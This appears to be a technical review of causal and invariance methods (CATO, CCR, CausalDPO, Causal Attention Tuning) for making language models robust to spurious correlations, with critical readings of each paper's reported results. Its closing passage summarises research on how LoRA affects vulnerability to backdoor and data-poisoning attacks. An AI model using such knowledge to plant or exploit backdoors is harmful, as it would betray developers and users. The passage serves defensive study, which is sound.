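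The opposite mistake is possible when the text causes the label. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting whether readers will vote a product review helpful, without letting the review's sentiment affect the prediction. Suppose that people who buy books write more positive reviews and also click "helpful" more freely. A predictor that judged only how well argued a review was would give similar scores to positive and negative reviews overall, as it should. But among the reviews voted helpful, the negative ones would tend to be better argued, because fewer of their readers were book buyers, who vote more freely. The penalty within each label would count the resulting difference in scores against the predictor, even though the predictor ignores sentiment.

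The causal direction also matters for CFT, which assumes that the text causes the label. If the rating comes first, editing the text can't change it, so P(y|do(x)) equals P(y) for every text and doesn't help predict the rating. Counterfactual invariance still makes sense in that case.

Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor after a shift, provided the shift changes only the non-causal link between the label and Z and leaves the overall label proportions unchanged. When the text causes the label and a confounder is present, the proof also assumes that the effects of the text and the confounder are additive. In practice, the penalties enforce the pattern and not invariance itself, so a model can show the right pattern on average and still change its prediction when someone edits a particular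 review.

### Rewriting the texts

Instead of penalising a model for using Z, a developer can break the link between Z and the label by creating the missing texts. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, do this for hospital notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to particular caregivers, so a model that diagnoses patients from notes may learn to recognise the caregiver's writing style. Feder and colleagues estimate what each of the K caregivers would have written about each of the N patients, and minimise the average loss over all the versions:

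(1/NK) Σ_i Σ_c loss(h(x̂_i(c)), y_i)

Here x̂_i(c) is an estimate of the note caregiver c would write about patient i, and h is the classifier. The label y_i stays the same because changing the author doesn't change the patient's condition.

Those notes are difficult to estimate because a language model asked to imitate a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure may include made-up high readings for everyone. The method, CATO, therefore matches similar patients using auxiliary data such as medications and lab results. It assumes that, among patients with the same auxiliary data, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what any caregiver would write.

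CATO has two versions. One asks a language model to rewrite a text in the style of matched examples. The other works on vector representations of the notes and borrows a method from economics called difference-in-differences. It takes an earlier note about patient i and finds a similar patient j whose discharge summary was by caregiver c. It then adds the change between patient j's earlier note and discharge summary to the vector for patient i's earlier note:

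x̂_i(c) = x_i,earlier + (x_j − x_j,earlier)

Feder and colleagues trained a medical version of BERT on notes from a Boston hospital and tested it on data from elsewhere. CATO raised OOD precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 in predicting clinical conditions, outperforming IRM, reweighting and an MMD penalty, but it did not improve results on ID data. Simply asking a language model for more examples slightly improved ID results but produced a smaller OOD gain than any of the other methods.

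They also tested the rewriting version on 1,755 restaurant reviews, using logistic regression as the classifier. The cue was whether a review mentioned the food, and they sampled the data so that the cue correlated with the rating at 0.72.

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 0.85 | 0.64 | – |
| Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.68 | 19% |
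| More examples from a language model | 0.80 | 0.62 | −10% |
| Rewriting in the style of a matched review | 0.84 | 0.70 | 29% |
| CATO | 0.84 | 0.75 | 52% |

CATO differs from the row above it by choosing matched reviews that differ in whether they mention the food. The extra five points are therefore the best estimate here of what the causal step adds, and the other six come from matching and rewriting. (Feder and colleagues write that matched rewriting without this choice doesn't improve performance, which their own figures contradict.)

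Reweighting needs only the existing examples and a record of the cue in each. It gives each example the weight P(y)P(c)/P(y,c), so that the label y and the cue c become independent in the weighted data. However, a few examples can get very large weights, which reduces the effective sample size. If a two-valued cue agrees with a balanced label 90% of the time, each conflicting example gets a weight of 5 and each agreeing one 0.56. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 10,000 weighted examples are then equivalent to about 3,600 ordinary ones. At 99% agreement, they are equivalent to about 400. Good rewrites avoid this reduction, and in Feder and colleagues' simulations, reweighting did better only when the rewrites were heavily corrupted.

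### When edited texts don't help

An older approach instead edits the part of the text that determines the label. Annotators change each example just enough to reverse its label, for instance by turning a positive review into a negative one, and the model trains on both versions. The unchanged text appears with both labels, so the model should learn to ignore it.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested this on natural language inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. Models trained on the edited data generalised no better than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data and were sometimes less robust on challenge examples.

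*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) explains why training on edited texts can fail to improve robustness. The features that annotators edit are reliable, but annotators make only a few kinds of edits, and the model may fail to learn reliable features that they leave unchanged. Suppose a review complains about a refund and calls the shop "awful", and the annotator changes only "awful" to "excellent". The complaint about the refund now appears once with each label, so the model learns from the pair that the complaint doesn't predict the reviewer's opinion. Joshi and He also found that edited data can strengthen existing spurious correlations.

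CATO avoids this problem because it changes the cue and keeps the label, but the developer has to know what the cue is, which paraphrasing doesn't require. In *When Distributions Shifts*, Aliyu, Chibuike and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to reword tweets in Yoruba and Igbo, two Nigerian languages, without changing the sentiment. They trained logistic regression on frozen sentence embeddings of the original tweets, the paraphrases or both.

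| Language | Training data | Validation, original tweets | Validation, paraphrases | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | Original | 67.87 | 66.02 | 67.99 |
| | Both | 69.99 | 68.98 | 68.92 |
| Igbo | Original | 75.90 | 64.29 | 72.83 |
| | Both | 73.70 | 68.95 | 71.76 |

Aliyu and colleagues treat the paraphrases as the shifted domain. On Igbo, training on both original and paraphrased text recovers 40% of the accuracy lost on paraphrases but lowers the test score by about a point. On Yoruba, the original model hardly loses any accuracy on paraphrases, so the share recovered means little. According to the abstract, the augmentation gives consistent gains, but the Igbo test scores don't support this.

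The comparison is also weak evidence about unseen domains, since training on both kinds of text already exposes the model to GPT-4o-mini's style. A test on tweets from another source or period would be more informative. Aliyu and colleagues attribute the Igbo result to paraphrases that were less faithful to the original meaning. Proverbs and sarcasm were especially difficult, and people had to correct some of those tweets by hand.

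### The Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier

Reweighting and CATO both need someone to record the cue for every training text. The Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier (CCR) instead infers which examples go against the cue. Zhou and Zhu (2024) introduced CCR in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, which appeared at a computational linguistics conference in 2025.

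CCR trains BERT in two stages. The first is standard fine-tuning with two additions, a new layer that summarises each text in 128 or 150 features and a penalty on correlations between those features. The second stage freezes everything except the final layer, which turns the features into a prediction, and retrains that layer with this loss:

L = (1/N) Σ_i (1/p̂_i) [ CE_i − λ (1/h) Σ_j log PNS_ij ]

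CE_i is the ordinary classification loss on text i, p̂_i sets the weight of that text, h is the number of features, and PNS_ij is a score for feature j.

The weights come from inverse propensity weighting, which corrects for samples that contain too many of some cases and too few of others. Ideally, p̂ would be the probability of a text's cue given its label. The cue isn't recorded, so Zhou and Zhu infer it from the first-stage model's mistakes. They assume that the model gets a text right when the cue agrees with the label and wrong when it doesn't, and set p̂ to each such group's share of the dataset. If the model gets 900 of the 1,000 texts in a class right, each of the other 100 receives nine times as much weight as each of the 900.

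Two earlier methods, JTT ("just train twice") and AFR (automatic feature reweighting), also give more weight to texts that a first model handled badly. Zhou and Zhu show that both are special cases of the same weighted loss and differ in how they estimate p̂.

What CCR adds is the feature score. PNS stands for the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which Pearl defined for causes in general. Here it is the probability that the prediction is correct with the feature present and would be wrong without it. To estimate it, CCR sets one feature at a time to zero and runs the final layer again. If p₁ is the probability of the correct label with the feature and p₀ the probability without it, Pearl's result gives

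PNS ≥ max(0, p₁ − p₀)

The paper prints a different bound, p₁ − (1 − p₀), which can't be right. If the classifier gives a feature no weight, p₁ and p₀ are equal and the feature's PNS should be zero, yet when both are 0.95 the printed formula gives a lower bound of 0.90. This may only be a misprint. If the code uses the same formula, though, training rewards a classifier for staying correct when any one feature is missing. That could well make the classifier more robust, but it doesn't select causes.

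Even the correct bound measures how the classifier uses a feature, not whether the feature causes the label. If the classifier relies on a site name, the name scores well on every text where it points to the right label and scores zero where it points to the wrong one, because removing it there would improve the prediction. CCR can therefore distinguish the site name from a real cause only through the texts where the name points to the wrong label, which is why the weights matter.

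### CCR's results

Zhou and Zhu measure robustness by worst-group accuracy. They divide the test set into groups by label and cue, and report the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. The test set as a whole need not come from a different distribution, but the worst group is usually one where the cue misleads. They use four datasets:

- CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the cue is a mention of an identity such as gender or race. In the training data, 58% of toxic comments contain one, compared with 38% of the others.
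- MultiNLI, an inference dataset where negation suggests a contradiction.
- Yelp reviews rewritten in the style of Hemingway if the rating was low and Shakespeare if it was high.
- Beer reviews, where the task is to predict the rating for palate. A comment on appearance goes with low ratings and a comment on aroma with high ones.

Each cell gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy:

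| Method | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Yelp | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 92.60 / 57.40 | 82.40 / 67.90 | 92.00 / 85.00 | 95.38 / 90.00 |
| JTT | 91.10 / 69.30 | 78.60 / 72.60 | 92.10 / 85.83 | 95.54 / 90.00 |
| AFR | 89.80 / 68.70 | 81.40 / 73.40 | 92.05 / 85.42 | 95.06 / 92.00 |
| CCR | 90.00 / 70.67 | 80.72 / 75.17 | 92.60 / 88.74 | 95.30 / 93.04 |

CCR has the best worst-group accuracy on all four datasets. If average accuracy is taken as the ID score and worst-group accuracy as the OOD score, CCR recovers between 38% and 57% of the accuracy lost out of distribution. Most of that improvement doesn't depend on the causal step, though. JTT achieves 11.9 points of CCR's 13.3-point gain on CivilComments, and AFR achieves 5.5 of 7.3 on MultiNLI. CCR beats the better of the two by 1.0 to 2.9 points.

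Zhou and Zhu also compare CCR with two methods that use group labels, which record both the label and the cue for each example. Group-DRO, which trains on the group with the highest loss, has a worst-group accuracy of 69.9 on CivilComments and 77.7 on MultiNLI. DFR, which retrains the last layer on a small set with group labels, has 70.1 and 74.7. CCR does about as well without using group labels in training. However, the best λ in their Yelp experiments was the one with the highest worst-group accuracy, which a developer can't calculate without group labels for some held-out data.

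An ablation on Yelp shows what each part contributes:

| Added to standard fine-tuning | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.00 | 85.00 |
| Uncorrelated features | 92.35 | 86.58 |
| Uncorrelated features and PNS | 92.35 | 87.01 |
| Uncorrelated features and weights | 92.45 | 87.01 |
| All three (CCR) | 92.60 | 88.74 |

Adding PNS to the other two parts raises worst-group accuracy by 1.7 points, nearly half of the total gain. The spacing of the scores implies that the worst group has only about 230 to 240 reviews, so 1.7 points is four reviews. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment once, with a single random seed, and took the baseline scores for CivilComments and MultiNLI from an earlier paper. Differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

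They provide some separate evidence that CCR changes what the model uses. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, to measure the influence of the misleading comments in 200 beer reviews. The comments had about a tenth as much influence with CCR as with standard fine-tuning, although their influence was small with every method.

### Invariance in preference tuning

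So far the model has had to choose a label. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, apply a similar idea to language models that recommend films, books or businesses. Their method, CausalDPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected one y_l. For a user with history x, the DPO loss is

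−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before preference tuning, σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred item more than the frozen copy did.

Preferences can depend on temporary circumstances. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, people bought more medical supplies and more fitness equipment, and a model might learn to predict an interest in one from an interest in the other. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO made their model recommend popular items even more often and obscure ones even less.

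CausalDPO has no record of such circumstances, so it infers environments by grouping the users' histories in each batch by the similarity of their internal representations. It then uses MMD to penalize differences between the groups in how the model scores preferred items. Zhao and colleagues derive this from the back-door formula, with the groups as the confounder. That formula requires averaging predictions over the groups, but the published algorithm instead adds the penalty to the ordinary DPO loss, which makes the method closer to Veitch and colleagues' penalties than to a back-door adjustment.

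The experiments use Llama-3.1-8B. For the film dataset MovieLens, the OOD test contains each user's latest interactions. For Book-Crossing, it also includes estimates of missing ratings, to imitate users who have seen every book. The scores below are hit rates, the percentage of cases in which the right item is among the top ten recommendations. BIGRec is a supervised method without preference tuning, and SDPO is a version of DPO for recommendation.

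| Method | MovieLens, ID | MovieLens, OOD | Books, ID | Books, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGRec | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.64 | 0.53 |
| SDPO | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.59 | 0.49 |
| CausalDPO | 0.79 | 0.61 | 1.77 | 0.64 |

CausalDPO scores highest in every column, but its score falls at least as much under the shift as the other methods' scores do. It drops by 0.18 points on MovieLens and 1.13 on books, compared with 0.13 and 1.11 for BIGRec. The method seems to improve recommendations overall without making them more robust to the shift.

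Zhao and colleagues report an average improvement of 205.9% over plain DPO on Book-Crossing. Plain DPO is a weak baseline there, with an OOD hit rate of 0.19. The supervised stage alone, without preference tuning, reached 0.52, which is almost three quarters of CausalDPO's gain over DPO. On MovieLens, the supervised stage alone scores 0.55, while CausalDPO scores 0.61 in the main results and 0.58 in the ablation. On a third dataset, of Yelp businesses, the supervised stage scores 1.47 and CausalDPO scores 1.53.

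CausalDPO infers the environments, so it needs only preference pairs, without environment labels. Training takes about 20% longer than with DPO. The inferred groups seem to reflect real influences, since they followed the popularity of businesses on Yelp and the passage of time on MovieLens. But the clustering step does not distinguish temporary circumstances from lasting differences in taste. If a group consists of people who like different films, the penalty discourages the model from using that difference too.

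## Causal Attention Tuning with full and low-rank training

Causal Attention Tuning (CAT) uses a record of the words that determine the answer in each training text to change which words a language model attends to. Reweighting instead needs a record of the misleading cue in each text. *CAT* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the method both by training every weight and with LoRA adapters.

### How labelled words become an attention target

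Attention is the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. At each position, it takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens up to that point, and the weights add up to 1. A model has many layers, each with several attention heads that compute their own weights.

For each task, people write the labelling instructions and a worked example. A language model, ChatGLM-4-air, then labels the training set. It receives each question with its answer and lists the important words and the earlier words that each one depends on. One of the handwritten examples asks how much farther some people at 659 feet must go to reach the end of a cave 762 feet deep. In its label, the answer, 103.0, depends on "659 feet", "762 feet" and the words "and" and "Answer".

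These labels are looser than a causal graph. The handwritten example for multiple-choice science questions marks the correct letter as depending on all four options. This shows that the model should read the options, but not which facts make one of them right.

CAT averages the attention weights over all layers and heads. At each position i that has a label, it computes C_i, the average weight on the labelled tokens, and N_i, the average weight on all the others. The added loss is

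L_attn = Σ_i max(0, α − C_i/N_i)

and the total loss is L_next + γL_attn, where L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The factor γ equals e^(−epoch), so the attention term loses almost two thirds of its weight with each pass through the data.

The threshold α sets how much attention the labelled tokens must get. The added loss is zero if their average attention is at least α times that of the other tokens. Han and colleagues found that values between 0.05 and 0.35 usually worked best. These are surprisingly low, since at α = 0.3 the labelled tokens need, on average, only 30% as much attention as the others.

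The reason is probably the attention sink, a token with little meaning, often the first in the text, that receives a large share of the attention. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, three of them labelled, and the first token receives 70% of the attention. If the other 99 share the rest equally, C_i/N_i is about 0.30. A threshold of 0.3 then requires only that the labelled tokens get about as much attention as ordinary ones, or about 0.9% of the total for all three.

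The loss also does not depend on where the remaining 99% goes. Because the weights add up to 1, moving attention from the sink to a spurious word leaves N_i unchanged. CAT therefore sets a minimum for attention to causal words but does not limit attention to spurious ones. *C²DLM* (2025), a later method for diffusion language models, adds a penalty for attention that its labels mark as unwanted. It also weights attention by the size of the vectors involved, because sinks can distort the raw values.

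### The Spurious Tokens Game

Han and colleagues built an artificial task in which they know the causes. Each question lists eight facts about a person, and the model predicts whether the risk of cancer is high or low. Only smoking, weight and exercise affect the answer. The risk is high if

1.2 × smoking + 0.7 × weight − exercise ≥ 7.2

In training and in the ID test, three spurious factors follow the causes exactly, rounded down to whole numbers. In the OOD test, all the factors vary independently. The first column of values below is an item from the paper, and the second is an invented OOD item:

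| Factor | Role | Paper's item | Invented OOD item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Cause | 2 | 9 |
| Weight | Cause | 1 | 8 |
| Exercise | Cause | 5 | 1 |
| Yellow fingers | 1.5 × smoking in training | 3 | 1 |
| Clothing size | Same as weight in training | 1 | 1 |
| Hormones | 0.5 × exercise in training | 2 | 5 |
| Room size | Irrelevant | 4 | 6 |
| Certain gene | Irrelevant | 4 | 2 |
| Formula and answer | | −1.9, low | 15.4, high |

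On the paper's item, a model gets the right answer whether it uses the causes or their copies. On the OOD item, a model that used the copies would infer little smoking, low weight and a lot of exercise, and would answer "low".

Han and colleagues used training sets of 400, 800 and 1,600 examples to see how the amount of data affects reliance on spurious factors. In the CFT experiments, more data helped standard fine-tuning because one review in ten contradicted the cue. Here no training example contradicts it, so a larger set does little to teach the model to rely on smoking rather than yellow fingers. A harder version of the game has 14 variables, 3,000 training examples and an answer between 0 and 100.

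### Results under full training and LoRA

The base models are TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion, and Llama-3.1, with 8 billion. Han and colleagues trained Llama only with LoRA. CAT and its baseline have the same settings in each case, so the LoRA rows compare CAT with plain LoRA. Each cell gives the accuracy of standard training followed by that of CAT:

| Model and training | Test | 400 examples | 800 examples | 1,600 examples | Hard version |
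|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, full | ID | 62.25 / 73.50 | 89.50 / 93.50 | 95.50 / 95.75 | 32.20 / 37.10 |
| | OOD | 53.50 / 63.75 | 60.75 / 66.25 | 65.25 / 77.00 | 4.10 / 6.10 |
| TinyLlama, LoRA | ID | 62.75 / 81.50 | 83.50 / 86.75 | 96.00 / 96.00 | 31.90 / 35.70 |
| | OOD | 59.25 / 65.50 | 56.75 / 63.50 | 61.50 / 69.50 | 5.90 / 9.30 |
| Qwen, full | ID | 55.00 / 74.00 | 94.50 / 94.50 | 95.50 / 95.75 | 56.60 / 62.50 |
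| | OOD | 53.50 / 62.50 | 79.00 / 79.00 | 79.75 / 83.25 | 25.40 / 55.90 |
| Qwen, LoRA | ID | 81.50 / 82.00 | 93.25 / 90.50 | 95.75 / 95.75 | 51.50 / 53.40 |
| | OOD | 78.50 / 78.50 | 82.00 / 88.00 | 82.00 / 84.25 | 38.70 / 46.10 |
| Llama, LoRA | ID | 90.50 / 94.00 | 93.25 / 93.50 | 96.00 / 96.75 | 57.80 / 61.40 |
| | OOD | 86.25 / 89.00 | 64.50 / 90.50 | 88.25 / 89.25 | 49.60 / 58.50 |

CAT has the higher OOD score in 18 of the 20 comparisons and ties in the other two, both of which use Qwen. The average OOD gain is 7.6 points, but ID accuracy also rises by 4.0, so about half of the gain seems to come from the models learning the task better. This is clearest with 400 examples, where Qwen with full training scores 55% on ID questions without CAT and 74% with it.

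With 1,600 examples, every model gets at least 95% of the ID questions right, with or without CAT, so this column is the clearest test of how much the models rely on the spurious factors. CAT recovers 39% of the accuracy lost out of distribution for TinyLlama with full training and 23% with LoRA. The shares are 22% and 16% for Qwen, and 13% for Llama. Even with CAT, accuracy falls by 7.5 to 26.5 points out of distribution.

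Han and colleagues quote the two largest gains in their abstract, 26 points for Llama with 800 examples and 30.5 for fully trained Qwen on the hard version. The median gain is about 6 points. Llama's 26-point gain depends on a dip in the baseline, which scores 86.25 with 400 examples, 64.50 with 800 and 88.25 with 1,600. Han and colleagues take the dip as a sign that spurious correlations make training unstable, but they used a single random seed, so it may be one bad run.

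They also searched for the best α on the easy version of the game, from 0.05 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. The paper lists a training set, an ID test set and an OOD test set for the game, but no validation set. If they chose α by test score, the table compares the best of several CAT runs with one baseline run.

The scores may also be closer to chance than they look. If the values from 1 to 10 are equally likely, the formula puts about a third of people at high risk, and a model that always answered "low" would be right 66% of the time. None of TinyLlama's standard OOD scores on the easy version reaches 66%. Han and colleagues give 50% as the score for random guessing, so they may have used equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk cases.

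CAT's gain is somewhat smaller with LoRA than with full training. Averaged over the four columns, it raises TinyLlama's OOD accuracy by 7.4 points with full training and 6.1 with LoRA, and Qwen's by 10.8 and 3.9. Most of the difference for Qwen comes from the hard version, since its gains on the easy version are 4.2 and 2.8.

Plain LoRA gives Qwen an average OOD accuracy of 70.3, about the same as full training with CAT (70.2). However, Qwen's learning rate on the easy version was ten times as high with LoRA as with full training, so this result can't be attributed to the low-rank constraint alone.

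### Established datasets

Han and colleagues also trained the models on the school maths problems in GSM8K and tested them on three other sets of arithmetic problems, ASDiv, MAWPS and SVAMP. The OOD columns average the three:

| Model and training | Standard, ID | CAT, ID | Standard, OOD | CAT, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, full | 13.04 | 14.18 | 14.94 | 16.20 |
| TinyLlama, LoRA | 8.87 | 8.64 | 15.07 | 15.07 |
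| Qwen, full | 45.34 | 47.08 | 64.35 | 66.36 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 47.23 | 50.04 | 73.30 | 74.33 |
| Llama, LoRA | 65.66 | 66.57 | 77.93 | 79.85 |

CAT gains at most two points out of distribution, and nothing for TinyLlama with LoRA. The other problem sets are easier than GSM8K, so the models score higher on them than on GSM8K, the data they trained for. Since accuracy doesn't drop out of distribution, the share of the drop recovered is not a meaningful measure here. These results can show that CAT helps with arithmetic, but they provide little evidence about spurious features.

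When Han and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset, the gains were similarly modest. On SVAMP, CAT gains half a point for Qwen with LoRA and for Llama, which amounts to one question. The largest gain is 7 points, for TinyLlama with LoRA on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. But this only raises the score from 14.14 to 21.17, still below the 25 or so expected from guessing among four options. The model may only have learned to give more of its answers in the expected form.

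### How the threshold affects the gain

On the game, raising α improved TinyLlama's accuracy both in and out of distribution up to a point, then lowered it. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict with the attention patterns the model learned in pretraining. Qwen with LoRA also improved gradually on the established datasets as α rose from 0.05 to 0.3.

For MAWPS, they report the average over six values of α, which avoids the advantage of choosing the best one. They did this with two sets of labels, one from ChatGLM-4-air and one from OpenAI's GPT-4o:

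| Model and training | Standard | CAT, average, ChatGLM labels | CAT, best α, ChatGLM labels | CAT, average, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, full | 38.98 | 41.85 | 45.52 | 41.65 |
| TinyLlama, LoRA | 29.78 | 29.82 | 30.02 | 29.86 |
| Qwen, full | 67.80 | 71.23 | 72.64 | 72.88 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 74.33 | 74.78 | 76.27 | 75.02 |
| Llama, LoRA | 89.83 | 90.03 | 90.55 | 89.79 |

CAT gains about three points on average with full training, but less than half a point with LoRA. The LoRA scores that Han and colleagues report for TinyLlama and Qwen in their main MAWPS comparison are the best of the six, although they say they chose among models using validation data.

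The schedule for γ matters less. Keeping γ at 1 throughout lowered fully trained Qwen's average over four datasets from 64.03 to 63.66 but raised its MAWPS score by two points.

### When the labels are wrong

All of CAT's causal knowledge comes from the labels. In the game, anyone who has the formula can label the causes correctly, but someone working from general knowledge would probably mark "certain gene" and "hormones" as causes of cancer, even though neither affects the answer. Han and colleagues print their labelling prompts for four established datasets but not for the game. The game results therefore show what CAT can do with good labels, but they don't show whether a language model can supply those labels.

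A developer with labels that good could take the simpler option of deleting the other five facts from every question. The ID and OOD questions would then be indistinguishable, so the drop in OOD accuracy should disappear. Han and colleagues compare CAT only with standard training, which uses no information about the causes.

If the labeller wrongly marked "yellow fingers" as a cause, CAT would count attention to it as attention to a cause. Since C_i averages over all the labelled tokens, the model could reach the threshold by attending to yellow fingers and ignoring smoking. Han and colleagues did not test deliberately wrong labels or measure how often ChatGLM-4-air makes mistakes. Their only evidence on label quality is the comparison with GPT-4o, whose labels did better in three of the five rows above, by at most 1.7 points. They recommend ChatGLM-4-air, which costs about $0.14 per million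 tokens of training data, compared with $18 for GPT-4o. They acknowledge that even careful experts may lead the labelling model to introduce biases absent from the training data.

Random labels would be a useful control. Han and colleagues cite earlier work that improved language models without causal labels, by moving excess attention away from sinks. Any label on an ordinary word also pushes attention away from sinks, so some of CAT's gain on the maths datasets could come from that shift.

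Training a model on human rationales, the passages that people mark as the reason for a label, may not make it more robust, even when the labels are right. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) tested models that select sentences from a passage and then answer from them. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, training on human rationales raised accuracy from 87.8% to 90.2%. Inserting a misleading sentence lowered accuracy by 5.3 points with that training and by 4.8 points without it. The model trained on rationales selected the inserted sentence in 89% of cases, while the model trained without them selected it in 56%.

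Later results are mixed. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites one study in which rationales helped a hate-speech detector in new domains and another in which they did not necessarily help out of distribution. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) proposes training only on rationales that are sufficient for an accurate prediction, but CAT does not filter them this way. Another way to rely less on written labels is to infer them. *Learning to Focus* identifies confounding tokens by comparing a model's gradients with a stronger model's, and removes those tokens during training.

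### Whether attention shows what a model uses

CAT assumes that a model relies more on the words it attends to more. Researchers have disputed this for years. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes 2019 experiments in which Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights that led to identical predictions. In the same year, Serrano and Smith found that removing the words with the most attention often changed little, while removing words with little attention sometimes caused severe failures.

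One reason is that a weight only scales a vector, so a large weight on a small vector contributes little. *Contribution Weights* (2026) describes a measure that also accounts for the vectors' size and direction. On every model and dataset tested, including GSM8K, it was better than raw attention at predicting which tokens mattered. CAT also simplifies by taking a plain average over heads, although heads differ in their roles and usefulness (*Learning to Attribute with Attention*, 2025).

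In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly raised the attention weights on articles, prepositions and punctuation in four models. They confirmed in two of them that these tokens received 16% to 24% more attention. Two models performed no better or worse, a third showed preliminary signs of harm, and in the fourth the effects roughly cancelled out. These results don't refute CAT, because Dangal and Shakya did not retrain the models or try to direct attention to the causes of an answer. During training, a model can adjust its other weights to use what it attends to.

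Han and colleagues' evidence on this question includes attention maps for TinyLlama, in which the causal words receive more attention after CAT. The added loss directly rewards this, so the maps confirm only that training worked as intended. The OOD scores are better evidence, because the OOD questions break the link between the causes and their copies. A model with the same ID accuracy can score higher on them only by depending less on the copies. TinyLlama's rise in OOD accuracy from 65.25 to 77.00 with 1,600 examples is therefore a sign that CAT changed what the model uses, although the remaining 19-point fall from ID to OOD suggests that it still uses the copies a good deal.

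## Causal constraints inside adapters

CAT adds the same attention loss in full fine-tuning and LoRA training, but its gains were somewhat smaller with LoRA. Other methods build the constraint into the adapter by dividing it into a part that should stay stable and a part that may vary. To judge these methods, we need to know how low-rank tuning affects OOD accuracy without any causal step.

### Low-rank tuning on its own

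Wang, He and Ling (2026), in *From Behavior to Geometry*, studied why LoRA often raises accuracy in the training domain but lowers it in others. They used word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, such as the river or the money sense of "bank". They asked whether training creates new directions in the model's internal vectors that separate one sense from another, or only reshapes directions from pretraining. They found new directions, concentrated in the middle layers and at the token positions that matter most for the task. They attribute both the tuned model's strong performance in its own domain and its poor transfer to these new directions.

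Low rank may not be the cause, since full fine-tuning can create new directions too. The trade-off also seems avoidable. Wang, He and Ling also tried a LoRA configuration that concentrates capacity in the middle layers, encourages variety among the low-rank directions and lightly calibrates the answer tokens. With the same training budget, it improved results both in the training domain and across domains. But it combines three changes, so the overall gain is not enough to establish that the location of the new directions was the problem.

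Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Too Much?*, found a less regular pattern. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on one set of questions and tested them on others. MedMCQA contains medical questions, and MathQA and GSM8K contain maths problems:

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama, before | Llama, after LoRA | Qwen, before | Qwen, after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
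| MedMCQA | Legal questions | 34.25 | 58.19 | 49.46 | 63.94 |
| MedMCQA | MathQA | 31.20 | 21.04 | 25.97 | 28.36 |
| MedMCQA | GSM8K | 81.65 | 74.37 | 58.30 | 77.48 |
| GSM8K | MedMCQA | 45.45 | 46.51 | 11.30 | 26.56 |
| GSM8K | Legal questions | 34.25 | 34.47 | 49.46 | 57.02 |
| GSM8K | MathQA | 31.20 | 22.32 | 25.97 | 32.74 |

Qwen improves in every row, while Llama loses 7 to 10 points in three of the six. Rathore and colleagues suggest that LoRA taught the models transferable skills where both tasks depend on recalling facts. Some of the gains probably came from learning the answer format instead. Qwen's starting score of 11.30 on MedMCQA is well below the 25 expected from guessing among four options. The scoring required an exact match, so Qwen must often have answered in the wrong form before fine-tuning. Llama's results on legal questions fit this explanation. It gains 24 points after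 training on multiple-choice medical questions and almost nothing after training on GSM8K, where the answers are free-form.

These cross-task scores compare LoRA with the model before fine-tuning, not with full fine-tuning. For that comparison, Rathore and colleagues cite Biderman and colleagues, who concluded that LoRA "learns less and forgets less". Rathore and colleagues also report a result consistent with this conclusion. Fine-tuning Llama on GSM8K lowered its GSM8K score from 81.65 to between 65 and 71 with LoRA, depending on the rank, and to 56.33 with full fine-tuning.

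However, a method could reduce forgetting of old skills without reducing reliance on spurious features, or vice versa. Han and colleagues' cancer-risk game tests reliance on a spurious feature directly. With 1,600 training examples, both TinyLlama and Qwen lost accuracy out of distribution, whether trained with plain LoRA or full training. The loss was larger with plain LoRA for TinyLlama and with full training for Qwen. *FiLoRA* (2026), which introduces an adapter for controlling the features a model relies on, also reports that removing spurious features made predictions unstable after both kinds of training. Training fewer weights does not appear to consistently increase or decrease a model's reliance on spurious features.

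### Corrupted training data is a different test

Research on LoRA's security uses "robustness" in a different sense. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study how much a model's updates change when someone tampers with the training examples. OOD tests change the test data instead and leave the training data as the developer collected them.

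One study found that LoRA resists backdoor attacks better than full fine-tuning does, but is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts training examples to make the model worse in general. The proposed explanation is that a low-rank update can represent only fairly simple changes to the model. This makes a planted trigger harder to learn, but it also makes the correct pattern harder to fit when bad examples distort the data. The rank and the size of the random starting values in LoRA's matrix A affect both results.

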